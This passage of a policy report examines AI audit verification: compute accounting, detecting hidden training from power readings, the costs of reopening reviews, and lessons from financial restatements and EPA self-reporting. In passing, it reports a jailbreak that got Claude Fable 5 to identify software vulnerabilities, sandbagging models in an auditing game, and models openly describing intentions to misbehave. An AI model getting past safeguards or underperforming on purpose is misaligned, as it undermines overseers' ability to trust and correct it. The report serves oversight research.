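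But chips that serve users often run well below 40% utilisation. At 10%, fewer than 28 trillion tokens would keep the same chips busy for the same 32 days, and an auditor who counted only FLOP would think that most of the work was missing. Auditors should therefore count chip-days as well. In the example, 20,000 chips for 32 days is 640,000 chip-days, and the developer should be able to say what they were used for.

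The boundary between inference and training is also unclear. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which looks like inference to someone monitoring the chips but is part of training. A developer could honestly record this compute as either, so the auditor has to define both terms before comparing totals.

Failed runs are another innocent reason why a developer's reported compute may fall short of what it used. When hardware breaks down, the developer usually returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. It may also abandon whole experiments. The developer may leave out this extra compute if the auditor asks only how much went into the finished model. A list of every job that ran on the chips should include the failed runs, and their logs and surviving checkpoints can show that they really failed. An abandoned run may still be material even if the failure is confirmed.

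Chips that the auditor does not know about are a more basic problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for the use of known data centres from checking that nobody has hidden ones. The calculation above does only the first. If the developer had rented another 5,000 chips under a subsidiary's name, every number in the calculation could be correct and the auditor could still miss the hidden run.

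### Detecting training from power use

Researchers have tried to check what chips are doing without relying on the developer's logs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces of its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

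One chip running for 90 days produces about 1.56 million five-second traces, and a 3% error rate would misclassify about 47,000 of them. An auditor therefore could not treat each error as a suspected violation and would have to look for long stretches of apparent training across many chips. The 97% figure comes from ordinary workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp tested training disguised as inference separately, with another 680 traces.

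*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a classifier to detect training from physical readings that the chip's management software already provides, so collecting them does not slow the chip down. It also considers operators who try to deceive the classifier. An auditor could collect such readings without attaching a probe to every chip, but would need to know that nobody had altered them.

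*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks at a whole data centre instead, which is closer to what an auditor would need. But its power data are simulated, because the researchers had no real data. The result still needs to be tested in a data centre with real cooling systems, breakdowns and customers.

The newest experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), returned to testing a single chip in November. It compares a classifier that learns from labelled examples of AI training with methods that check whether the chip's activity matches the work its operator declared. These methods suit an auditor who knows what the developer claims but cannot predict what it might be hiding.

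These methods would be most useful if a developer claimed that a group of chips had done only inference. They would help much less in the worked example, where the developer openly used the chips for training, because a hidden training run could look much like the declared one. The auditor would still need logs and checkpoints to tell the two runs apart.

### Which methods auditors can use now

In 2025, Baker and colleagues considered interviews and whistleblower programmes the easiest methods to start using. Neither requires new technology, though a small, loyal group could keep a secret despite both. They expected that violators could still evade methods based on chips and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Their working paper concerns governments determined to hide violations, so an auditor of a cooperative company has an easier job.

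*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave a more optimistic assessment of compute accounting, rating it moderately feasible within a year of June 2025. That year has passed, and no frontier developer appears to have published a complete account of its compute use that an outsider has verified.

Chips could eventually keep better records of their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes signed measurements of each chip's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining such measurements to show that known jobs used all of a data centre's capacity, leaving none for a hidden run. The developer would not have to reveal what the jobs contained. These records would help with future audits, but auditors could not use them to reconstruct a run on chips that did not keep them.

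| Method | What it can help to confirm | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews and protected whistleblowing | That an undeclared run or hidden test result exists | Usable now, but depends on people being willing to talk |
| Job logs, chip inventories and cloud bills | How the developer used its known chips | Usable now if the developer kept the records and grants access |
| Rerunning part of the training | That a declared run was real and the claimed compute plausible | Possible on samples with the developer's help; weak against deliberate forgery |
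| Power and chip readings | Whether a chip was training or doing something else | Promising in small tests; unproven across a real data centre |
| Signed records from chips | How much work each chip did | Proposed for future hardware and software |

In the worked example, an auditor could start with the scheduler log and the training run's speed, then interview the engineers who managed the chips. That might explain the gap within days. If the developer had deleted the logs, power readings from the same months might show that the chips were busy, but probably not what they produced.

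The audit contract should say what happens if a developer fails to keep or hand over the agreed records. Baker and colleagues note that arms-control agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. An AI auditor could similarly report that failure as a violation, without claiming to have found a hidden run.

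## What repeated work, delay and mistaken reliance cost

Reopening a review takes the auditor's and the developer's time, and a hold on the model also burdens its users. Leaving a wrong finding in place mostly harms other people, such as customers who trusted it or bystanders. The auditor and the developer therefore have a reason to wait too often, because they bear most of the burden of reopening but little of the harm from waiting.

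### What the auditor and the developer pay

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit up to several million dollars a year. They considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice at the time, so their AAL-2 estimate can't rest on much experience. Automation might lower these costs, but auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise.

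A reopened review should usually cost less than a full audit, because the auditor retests only the claims in doubt. An auditor working for a fixed fee would bear the cost of the extra work unless the contract provides otherwise. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so reopening one would take staff time away from the next.

The developer's staff have to find records, answer questions and set up old models for testing. The staff who know the answers may also be testing the next model. Delaying that model would probably cost much more than the review.

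Two recent delays suggest what developers will accept, although neither came from a reopened audit. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and monitoring work, and that smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time. A six-week delay therefore costs a developer less than six weeks of its whole research budget.

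### Evidence from financial restatements

Nobody appears to have measured what it costs to correct an AI audit, but there is plenty of evidence about corrections to company accounts. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. If the errors are serious, a US company must file a non-reliance notice within four business days of deciding that the old accounts are unreliable. Restatements for such errors occurred at a rate of about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Publication on Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025).

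Companies that find an accounting error usually warn investors quickly but can take months to work out the correct figures. Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *Bringing Darkness to Light*, studied 154 companies that announced an error between 2004 and 2009 without saying how large it was. About 94% filed the notice within six calendar days of discovering the problem. The companies took an average of 92 days (median 52.5) to publish the details. Lease errors took about 41 days on average, while errors in stock-based pay took 116. Companies with an accounting expert chairing the board's audit committee took about 38% less time, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

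Schmidt and Wilkins deliberately chose difficult cases. In a broader sample, Audit Analytics' *Long-Term Capital Market Consequences of Financial Restatements* found that 431 of 966 restatements took more than 30 days. The sample excluded another 513 in which the company published the warning and the corrected accounts on the same day. Including them lowers the share to about 29%.

Share prices usually fall when a company announces a restatement, but the size of the fall varies widely. *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements* (Scholz, 2008) found that prices fell by an average of 9.5% relative to the market in 1997–2000, but only 1.3% in 2001–2006. One reason is that fraud played a part in 29% of restatements in 1997 but only 2% in 2006. Tysiac reported in the *Journal of Accountancy* that the average fall for restatements from 2003 to 2012 was 2.3%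 with a non-reliance notice and 0.6% without one.

If a company overstated its profits, some investors had already paid too much for its shares, so part of the fall reflects an earlier loss that the correction revealed rather than caused. Investors may also overreact or begin to doubt the company's other figures. Audit Analytics found that shares rose about 1% more than the market in the second month after companies filed corrected accounts, which is consistent with some overreaction.

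### Prominent and quiet corrections

*Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) compared companies that put an accounting error in a headline with companies that mentioned it less prominently.

| Where the company disclosed the error | Average return over three days | Average return over 20 days | Companies sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline of a press release | −8.3% | −7.9% | 27% |
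| Body of a press release, usually about earnings | −4.0% | −6.4% | 16% |
| Footnote to the revised figures | −1.5% | −3.2% | 0% |

The gap between errors disclosed in the headline of a press release and those disclosed in the body shrank from 4.3 percentage points to 1.5, which was no longer statistically significant. Investors seem to have underestimated some of the less prominent errors at first, then corrected their estimates. Disclosing an error one level less prominently also roughly halved the odds of a lawsuit.

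Companies may be more likely to bury small errors, which would explain part of the difference. *Do stealth restatements convey material information?* found that restatements disclosed only in regular reports were less likely to affect net income, and that share prices did not react to them for up to 22 trading days. When Files and colleagues accounted for the seriousness of the error, the prominence of the disclosure still made a difference over three days but not over the longer period. A quiet correction may therefore protect the share price only briefly but protect the company from lawsuits for longer.

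An AI developer would have a similar reason to put a correction where few people will look, such as in a report on a different model. Anthropic disclosed the chain-of-thought leak in such a report. A rule requiring prominent corrections would also need enforcement. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that about 17% of the restating companies it identified between August 2004 and September 2005 did not appear to have filed the required notice.

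Much of the financial evidence does not apply to AI, because shares are priced every trading day and audit findings are not. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, so investors could now react to a correction. But the share price would reflect what they thought the correction meant for Anthropic's profits, and might not reflect harm to people who never bought a share or used the model.

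AI developers also have fewer outsiders who can reassess a quiet correction, because a financial analyst can recalculate a company's profits from published accounts but cannot rerun a confidential test on a model. In the restatement study, most of the later fall in share prices came at companies that at least three analysts followed, which suggests that the analysts helped investors reassess the original announcement.

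The length of financial investigations is also only a rough guide to how long an AI audit would take. Accountants look for the correct figure for a year that is over. An AI auditor may get different results from different testing methods, and might finish with no single corrected figure to publish.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Users can lose access to a model while someone investigates it, as happened in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way past those safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

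Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate one attack, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. If these findings are right, the hold prevented little harm. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government had to decide before the tests were complete.

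Users still had Anthropic's other models during the hold, so they lost only the advantage of the newest ones. Some disruption continued afterwards because Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The developer's loss is just as hard to measure. Before the government lifted the order, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated that Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion in 90 days in a bad scenario. Afterwards, it put that figure at about $720 billion. Its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from one model of the company and leave out users' losses.

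### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor has reported that a model's safeguards are adequate, but a newly discovered fact suggests a 10% chance that the finding is wrong. If it is, people who rely on it suffer $20 million in harm each week. The next scheduled review is 26 weeks away. The auditor could instead reopen the review now, which would take six weeks and cost $1 million.

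This calculation assumes for now that either review is certain to find any error and that the harm would then stop. The expected cost of waiting is the chance of error multiplied by the weekly harm and the number of weeks. A hold would cost users and the developer $5 million a week but prevent all the harm while the hold lasted. A public correction would cost $200,000 and halve reliance on the finding, and therefore the harm.

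| Response | Calculation, in $ million | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | 10% × 20 × 26 | $52 million |
| Corrected disclosure alone | 0.2 + 10% × 10 × 26 | $26.2 million |
| Reopening | 1 + 10% × 20 × 6 | $13 million |
| Reopening with corrected disclosure | 0.2 + 1 + 10% × 10 × 6 | $7.2 million |
| Reopening with a hold | 1 + 5 × 6 | $31 million |

Reopening costs a quarter as much as deferral, even though the finding is probably right. Adding a hold more than doubles the cost of reopening. Each week of the hold is certain to cost $5 million but prevents an expected $2 million in harm (a 10% chance of $20 million).

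Without disclosure, the hold pays for itself only if the chance of error is above 25%, because 25% of $20 million is $5 million. The length of the investigation makes no difference to this threshold, since each extra week adds to both sides. More generally, a hold is worthwhile if:

chance of error > weekly cost of the hold ÷ weekly harm if the finding is wrong

The threshold for reopening the review is much lower. Reopening costs $1 million and, if the finding is wrong, prevents 20 weeks of possible harm, or $400 million. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.25%. If the chance is between 0.25% and 25%, the auditor should reopen the review and the developer should leave the model available.

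Treating reopening and holding as one decision would lead to unnecessary holds in some cases and unnecessary deferrals in others. At a 10% chance of error, reopening with a hold costs $31 million and deferral costs $52 million, so the hold looks sensible, but reopening without it would be better still. At 5%, deferral costs $26 million and looks better than reopening with a hold, but reopening alone would cost $7 million.

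Reopening with a hold can cost less than reopening alone if the hold is narrower. Suppose the developer could suspend only the riskiest uses, at a cost of $1 million a week, and prevent $15 million of the $20 million in weekly harm. The expected cost of reopening with this hold would be $10 million. But the developer must be able to suspend some uses or users and not others, which Anthropic could not do in June.

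The developer may still prefer deferral, because it does not bear all these costs. If it expects to pay only 1% of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, deferral costs it about $520,000. If it also has to pay for the second review, reopening costs it about $1.12 million. Deferral would then be cheaper for the developer but would cost everyone together $39 million more than reopening.

### Changing the figures

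The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves out disclosure.

| Change to the example | Deferral | Reopening | Reopening with a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $52 million | $13 million | $31 million |
| Chance of error is 3% | $15.6 million | $4.6 million | $31 million |
| Chance of error is 40% | $208 million | $49 million | $31 million |
| Next review is 7 weeks away | $14 million | $13 million | $31 million |
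| Reopened review takes 13 weeks | $52 million | $27 million | $66 million |
| Weekly harm is $400,000 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $31 million |

Reopening remains cheaper than deferral unless the next review is very soon or the possible harm is small. The 3% row matches the annual rate of serious restatements, but that rate covers companies in general, and a finding is probably more likely to be wrong when there is a specific new reason to doubt it.

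The 13-week row uses roughly the average time that Schmidt and Wilkins found for difficult restatements. At that length, reopening is still worthwhile, but a hold for the whole investigation costs more than deferral. A regulator that expects a long investigation could set a short hold and renew it only if the early evidence raises the chance of error above 25%.

Corrected disclosure looks cheap mainly because the example assumes that readers can stop relying on the finding at no cost. An insurer might be able to add a condition to its policy, or a customer might have staff check the model's work. But if half the users stopped using the model, they and the developer might lose half of what a full hold costs, or $2.5 million a week. Reopening with disclosure would then cost $22.2 million, more than reopening quietly. A correction is therefore more useful if it specifies which uses are in doubt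 and what precautions would help. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that developers would respond to costly corrections by disclosing less.

### If the second review is wrong

A second examination may miss the error, or report one that isn't there. Suppose it finds 80% of real errors but wrongly reports an error in 10% of correct findings. Whenever the auditor reports an error, the developer suspends the model for the remaining 20 weeks, at a cost of $100 million.

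The expected cost of reopening then rises from $13 million to $38 million:

- $1 million for the review
- $12 million in harm while the auditor works
- $8 million in later harm from errors that the auditor misses
- $8 million for suspensions that are justified
- $9 million for suspensions that are not

This is still less than deferral, even though more than half of the reported errors are false alarms. False alarms are common because the original finding is right 90% of the time, so the auditor has many more chances to flag a sound finding by mistake than to catch a faulty one.

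Waiting could be the better choice if the second review were much less accurate. In the second phase of the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models and falsely accused two of the three that were not sandbagging. If an auditor made errors at the same rates here, and every accusation led to a suspension, reopening would cost $98 million.

The suspensions would account for $65 million of that. The developer could avoid most of the damage by treating the auditor's report as evidence and applying the 25% rule again before suspending anything. After a report from the better auditor, the chance of error would be about 47%, which justifies a hold. After a report from the worse auditor, it would be about 8%, slightly lower than before the review, because that auditor flags sound findings more often than faulty ones.

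### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

These calculations work best for harms that are fairly common and repairable, such as customers losing money because a model makes mistakes. A very small chance of catastrophe can outweigh every other figure. Suppose a wrong finding also brings a 1 in 100,000 chance each week of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That adds $10 million to the expected weekly harm, and a hold is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about 17%. If the weekly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A few months without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case, so that record would not help the auditor tell which probability is closer to the truth.

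Irreversible harm also makes timing more important. Suppose the developer plans to publish the model's weights in two weeks, but a review would take six. If the finding is wrong, publication will cause $2 billion in irreversible harm. Reopening without delaying publication would have an expected cost of $201 million. Delaying publication for six weeks, again at $5 million a week, would reduce this to $31 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1.5%.

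Adding up expected costs also treats a dollar of lost revenue like a dollar of harm to someone who never agreed to the risk. No AI developer could compensate everyone after a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits would not make it careful enough. A regulator could instead start with a limit, such as a mandatory hold whenever there is credible evidence that a model could help someone kill large numbers of people. It could then compare costs only among responses within that limit.

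The regulator would then have to decide what counts as credible evidence. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling a model over one narrow way past its safeguards would essentially halt new releases if applied to every developer. It also argued that perfect safeguards are probably not possible yet. A limit that any flaw could trigger would therefore stop nearly every model, including many that pose no unusual danger. A more workable limit would depend on what the flaw lets someone do that they could not already do with other available tools.

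## Whether strict responses make developers disclose less

Anthropic itself found most of the faults it disclosed in 2026. If every such admission led an auditor to reopen a review, developers might keep quiet about faults or stop looking for them. But a developer that faces no consequences for admitting a fault has little reason to do so quickly. It could learn in March that a safety claim was wrong, release its new model in April and admit the mistake in June.

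No one seems to have measured either effect among AI developers. But economists have modelled the choice, and researchers have studied how companies responded when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered them lower fines for reporting their own violations.

### Kaplow and Shavell's model

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled an authority that lets people report their own violations. In their model, a violator reports when the penalty for reporting is no greater than the expected penalty for staying silent.

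Suppose a developer has broken a rule, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out and fining it $10 million. The expected fine for staying silent is $2 million, so the developer will report only if the penalty for reporting is $2 million or less.

A reporting penalty of exactly $2 million doesn't make breaking the rule more attractive, because the developer expects to pay $2 million on average whether or not it confesses. But it saves the regulator effort, because developers that have confessed no longer need to be caught. A regulator that inspects 20% of 1,000 developers carries out 200 inspections. If 100 violators confess, it can inspect 20% of the remaining 900 with only 180. Violators that confess also bear less risk, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a chance of a much larger penalty.

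Cutting the penalty further would make companies more willing to report violations, but it would also do less to deter them from breaking the rule. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) describes later work by Innes, who found that treating confessions leniently can lead companies to take less care to prevent violations.

### Lenient penalties and strict safety responses

A regulator can waive the fine for a candid developer and still insist on a hold or a reopened review, because these protect people from the danger rather than punish the developer's fault. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether the developer disclosed that ability or an outsider discovered it.

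However, the hold also costs the developer money, and the developer will take that into account before it confesses. Adding this cost to both sides of Kaplow and Shavell's rule gives a new condition for reporting:

penalty for reporting + cost of safety response ≤ chance of discovery × (penalty if caught + cost of safety response)

The table keeps the 20% chance of discovery and the $10 million fine.

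| Cost of the safety response to the developer | Expected cost of silence | Highest penalty at which the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 million | $2 million |
| $1 million, for a reopened review | $2.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $5 million, for a review and a short hold | $3 million | None, since reporting costs $5 million even without a penalty |

In the last row, the developer would stay silent even if the regulator waived the fine for reporting, so the regulator has to raise the expected penalty for concealment. Doubling the fine for concealment to $20 million would be just enough if reporting carried no penalty. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would do more, because the developer would then report even if it had to pay $2.5 million.

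Strict safety responses can discourage developers from disclosing capabilities or compute use. State fines for false statements are small compared with the likely cost of delaying a major model, so waiving them would probably change few decisions about disclosure. Protected whistleblowing and compute accounting may do more for candour than leniency, because they make secrets harder to keep.

### Developers that have not looked

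Kaplow and Shavell assumed that violators know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that a company often has to search for its violations first. At its Texas plants, for example, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks, which produced at least four million readings to analyse.

A search also leaves records that an unhappy employee might leak or a court might demand. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5% if the developer never looks for a fault, but 20% once its staff have found it and written about it. With a $10 million fine, finding the fault raises the expected penalty from $500,000 to $2 million. A developer that already knows about the fault would accept a $2 million penalty for reporting it, but one that only suspects a fault would do better not to look.

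In earlier work, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed lowering the fine when the company's own search helped the regulator find the violation. In this example, a fine of $2.5 million would bring the expected penalty back to $500,000, so the company would lose nothing by searching. They did not think the company should have to confess to get the lower fine, because finding and fixing a violation privately might itself be a success.

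Fixing a fault in private works better for a leaking pipe than for a fault that affects an audit finding, because people may go on relying on a finding that was never true. An auditor could instead make certain searches a condition of the audit, such as a monthly check of what graders can read during training. The developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the search, though it might still do it badly.

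### EPA's Audit Policy

EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. A company that discovers a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine, or 75% of that part if it discovers the violation some other way. The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and before EPA announces an inspection, and normally has 60 days to fix the problem. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeats of the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years.

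The company still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. Stafford explains that otherwise a company could profit by deliberately breaking a rule and then confessing.

The same principle could discourage AI developers from deliberately delaying disclosure. The developer in the opening example would lose its discount by waiting from March to June, and would have to give up what it earned from releasing its model on time. But the regulator would need to know when the developer's staff found the mistake, and developers often leave that date vague. Anthropic might not have qualified for leniency over its larger chain-of-thought leak, because it had already disclosed a similar one.

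Pfaff and Sanchirico examined 137 cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations. They compared these with violations that EPA found through standard enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the confessed violations but only 17.0% of the others. The average proposed fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 under the policy and $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one set of 600 confessed violations, 511 concerned a telephone company's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

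Companies may have confessed to paperwork errors to distract EPA from worse problems, but Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this. The discount may also explain the pattern. If a company that confesses has to pay back its savings but not the punitive part of the fine, it gains by confessing only when the punitive share of the fine is greater than its chance of escaping detection. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the punitive share has to be above 80%. It was 98% for the telephone company, which had saved little by not sending in forms. A company that had avoided buying expensive pollution equipment would have had much more to pay back.

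### What prompted companies to confess

*Turning Themselves In* found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for attention. Larger facilities also reported more. The paper found some evidence that state laws granting immunity increased reporting, but none that keeping companies' internal audits out of court did. Stafford similarly found that frequently inspected hazardous-waste facilities were more likely to report their own violations.

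In *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, Stretesky compared all 551 companies that confessed during his study period with companies that had not. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement had encouraged companies to confess. His result may differ from those of the other two studies because he compared whole companies, while they compared individual facilities. An inspection might frighten the manager of one plant without changing the policy of the company that owns it.

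### Whether confession led to improvement

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They looked at how often regulators inspected each facility and at accidents and other abnormal events, such as tank leaks, that released toxic chemicals. Nearly 3,500 facilities of all kinds used the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003.

On average, facilities that confessed later had fewer abnormal releases, and regulators inspected them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records. Those with poor records showed no such improvement, and regulators did not scrutinize them less. The published version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) also reported that companies improved after confessing. Some may have been improving anyway, and confessed because they had recently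 started to take compliance seriously.

Stafford also found that regulators inspected facilities less after a confession, but in her data facilities with poor records benefited more. She warned that companies might confess to avoid inspections. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that confessed, while another said he would be more suspicious.

Toffel and Short argue that a confession is informative only if it has a downside for the company, because otherwise a badly run company can confess as easily as a well-run one. This is a reason not to forgive everything AI developers admit, since an auditor would then learn little about a developer from its willingness to admit things.

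### How far the EPA evidence applies to AI

More than 10,000 organisations have used EPA's policy since 1995, according to National Law Review. An average across thousands of companies is a poor guide to what any one of a handful of AI developers will do. EPA also had detailed rules and inspectors who could turn up at a plant. An AI developer that discovers an unexpected capability may not have broken any rule, and might reasonably expect nobody else to notice.

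The policy also gives no discount to companies that caused serious harm, and those cases matter most for AI safety. The studies therefore give little idea of whether leniency would persuade a developer to admit something dangerous. An AI developer's admission can also lead to worldwide news coverage, which a regulator can't protect it from, whereas a missing form at a telephone exchange rarely makes the news.

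The finding that outside pressure prompts confessions seems the most likely to apply to AI developers. It is consistent with Anthropic's test incidents, which the company found only after outside prompting. The prevalence of paperwork errors also suggests that a disclosure scheme should not be judged by the number of admissions it collects.

EPA offers special terms to new owners who want a "clean start" at a facility they have just bought. An AI regulator could do something similar for developers that are new to deep audits, by waiving penalties for old faults they declare at the start of their first audit. It would still need to act on any faults that remained dangerous.

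### Redwood Research's response to Anthropic

Outsiders can criticise a fault without discouraging its disclosure, as Redwood Research did after Anthropic disclosed its larger chain-of-thought leak. Redwood called Anthropic's processes inadequate and argued that the company should have reworked them after the first leak. It also thanked Anthropic for reporting the problem so openly and urged it to keep doing so.

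Redwood's criticism was specific enough to be useful. Redwood suggested changing a model's chain of thought but not the rest of its answer, then checking whether the grade changed. If it did, the grader could probably see the reasoning. Redwood guessed that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training.

After harsh criticism in April, Anthropic still disclosed the missing filters in August and the fourth break-in in September. This is weak evidence about other developers, because Redwood could damage Anthropic's reputation but could not delay a model, and by September Anthropic was under other pressure to disclose.

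Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. Redwood based this partly on how openly the models described their intentions to misbehave, and partly on what it had heard about OpenAI's efforts. The praise may be deserved, but comparisons like this can put candid developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that admits graders saw its models' reasoning will look worse than one that has the same problem and doesn't disclose it. An auditor can make the comparison fairer by running the same check at every developer.

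### Why an auditor might not want to reopen

Even if the developer is candid, the auditor may prefer not to reopen the review, because the developer may be paying it, as Illinois's law allows. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million a year from a developer for the next five years, and thinks reopening a review would raise its chance of losing this work by 20 percentage points. Reopening would then cost it $1 million in expected fees, on top of the cost of the review.

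Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, since an unpaid auditor such as METR still depends on good relations with developers. Reopening an audit can also embarrass the auditor, because it shows that the auditor missed something. The embarrassment is worst when the auditor skipped a test it should have run, which is also when the finding most needs another look. Reopening is less embarrassing for an auditor that stated its blind spots in the original report.

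Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they know these conflicts well but also have a stake in which remedies are adopted.

| Remedy | How it could help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure of financial ties | Readers can see how much the auditor depends on the developer | The dependence remains, and an unpaid auditor may still need access |
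| Standard terms of engagement | Developers find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor | A developer may still choose among auditors that accept the same terms |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs at auditors and developers | Staff have less reason to please a future employer | There are few qualified people, and this keeps some of them out of work they could do |
| Other ways of paying auditors, such as a common fund | No single developer controls the fee | Developers still control access, and a few of them might supply most of the fund |
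| An "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation | Someone can check an auditor's decision not to reopen | It would need expert staff and access to the same confidential evidence |

Brundage and colleagues model the last of these on the PCAOB, whose inspectors still find many poor audits.

Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Legislators could count prompt action on late-discovered facts as one of those practices. Ignoring a credible warning would then put an auditor's protection at risk, giving auditors a selfish reason to reopen reviews. They might also reopen reviews over trivial facts, so the rule should let them leave a finding unchanged if they record the fact, when they learned of it and why they didn't act.
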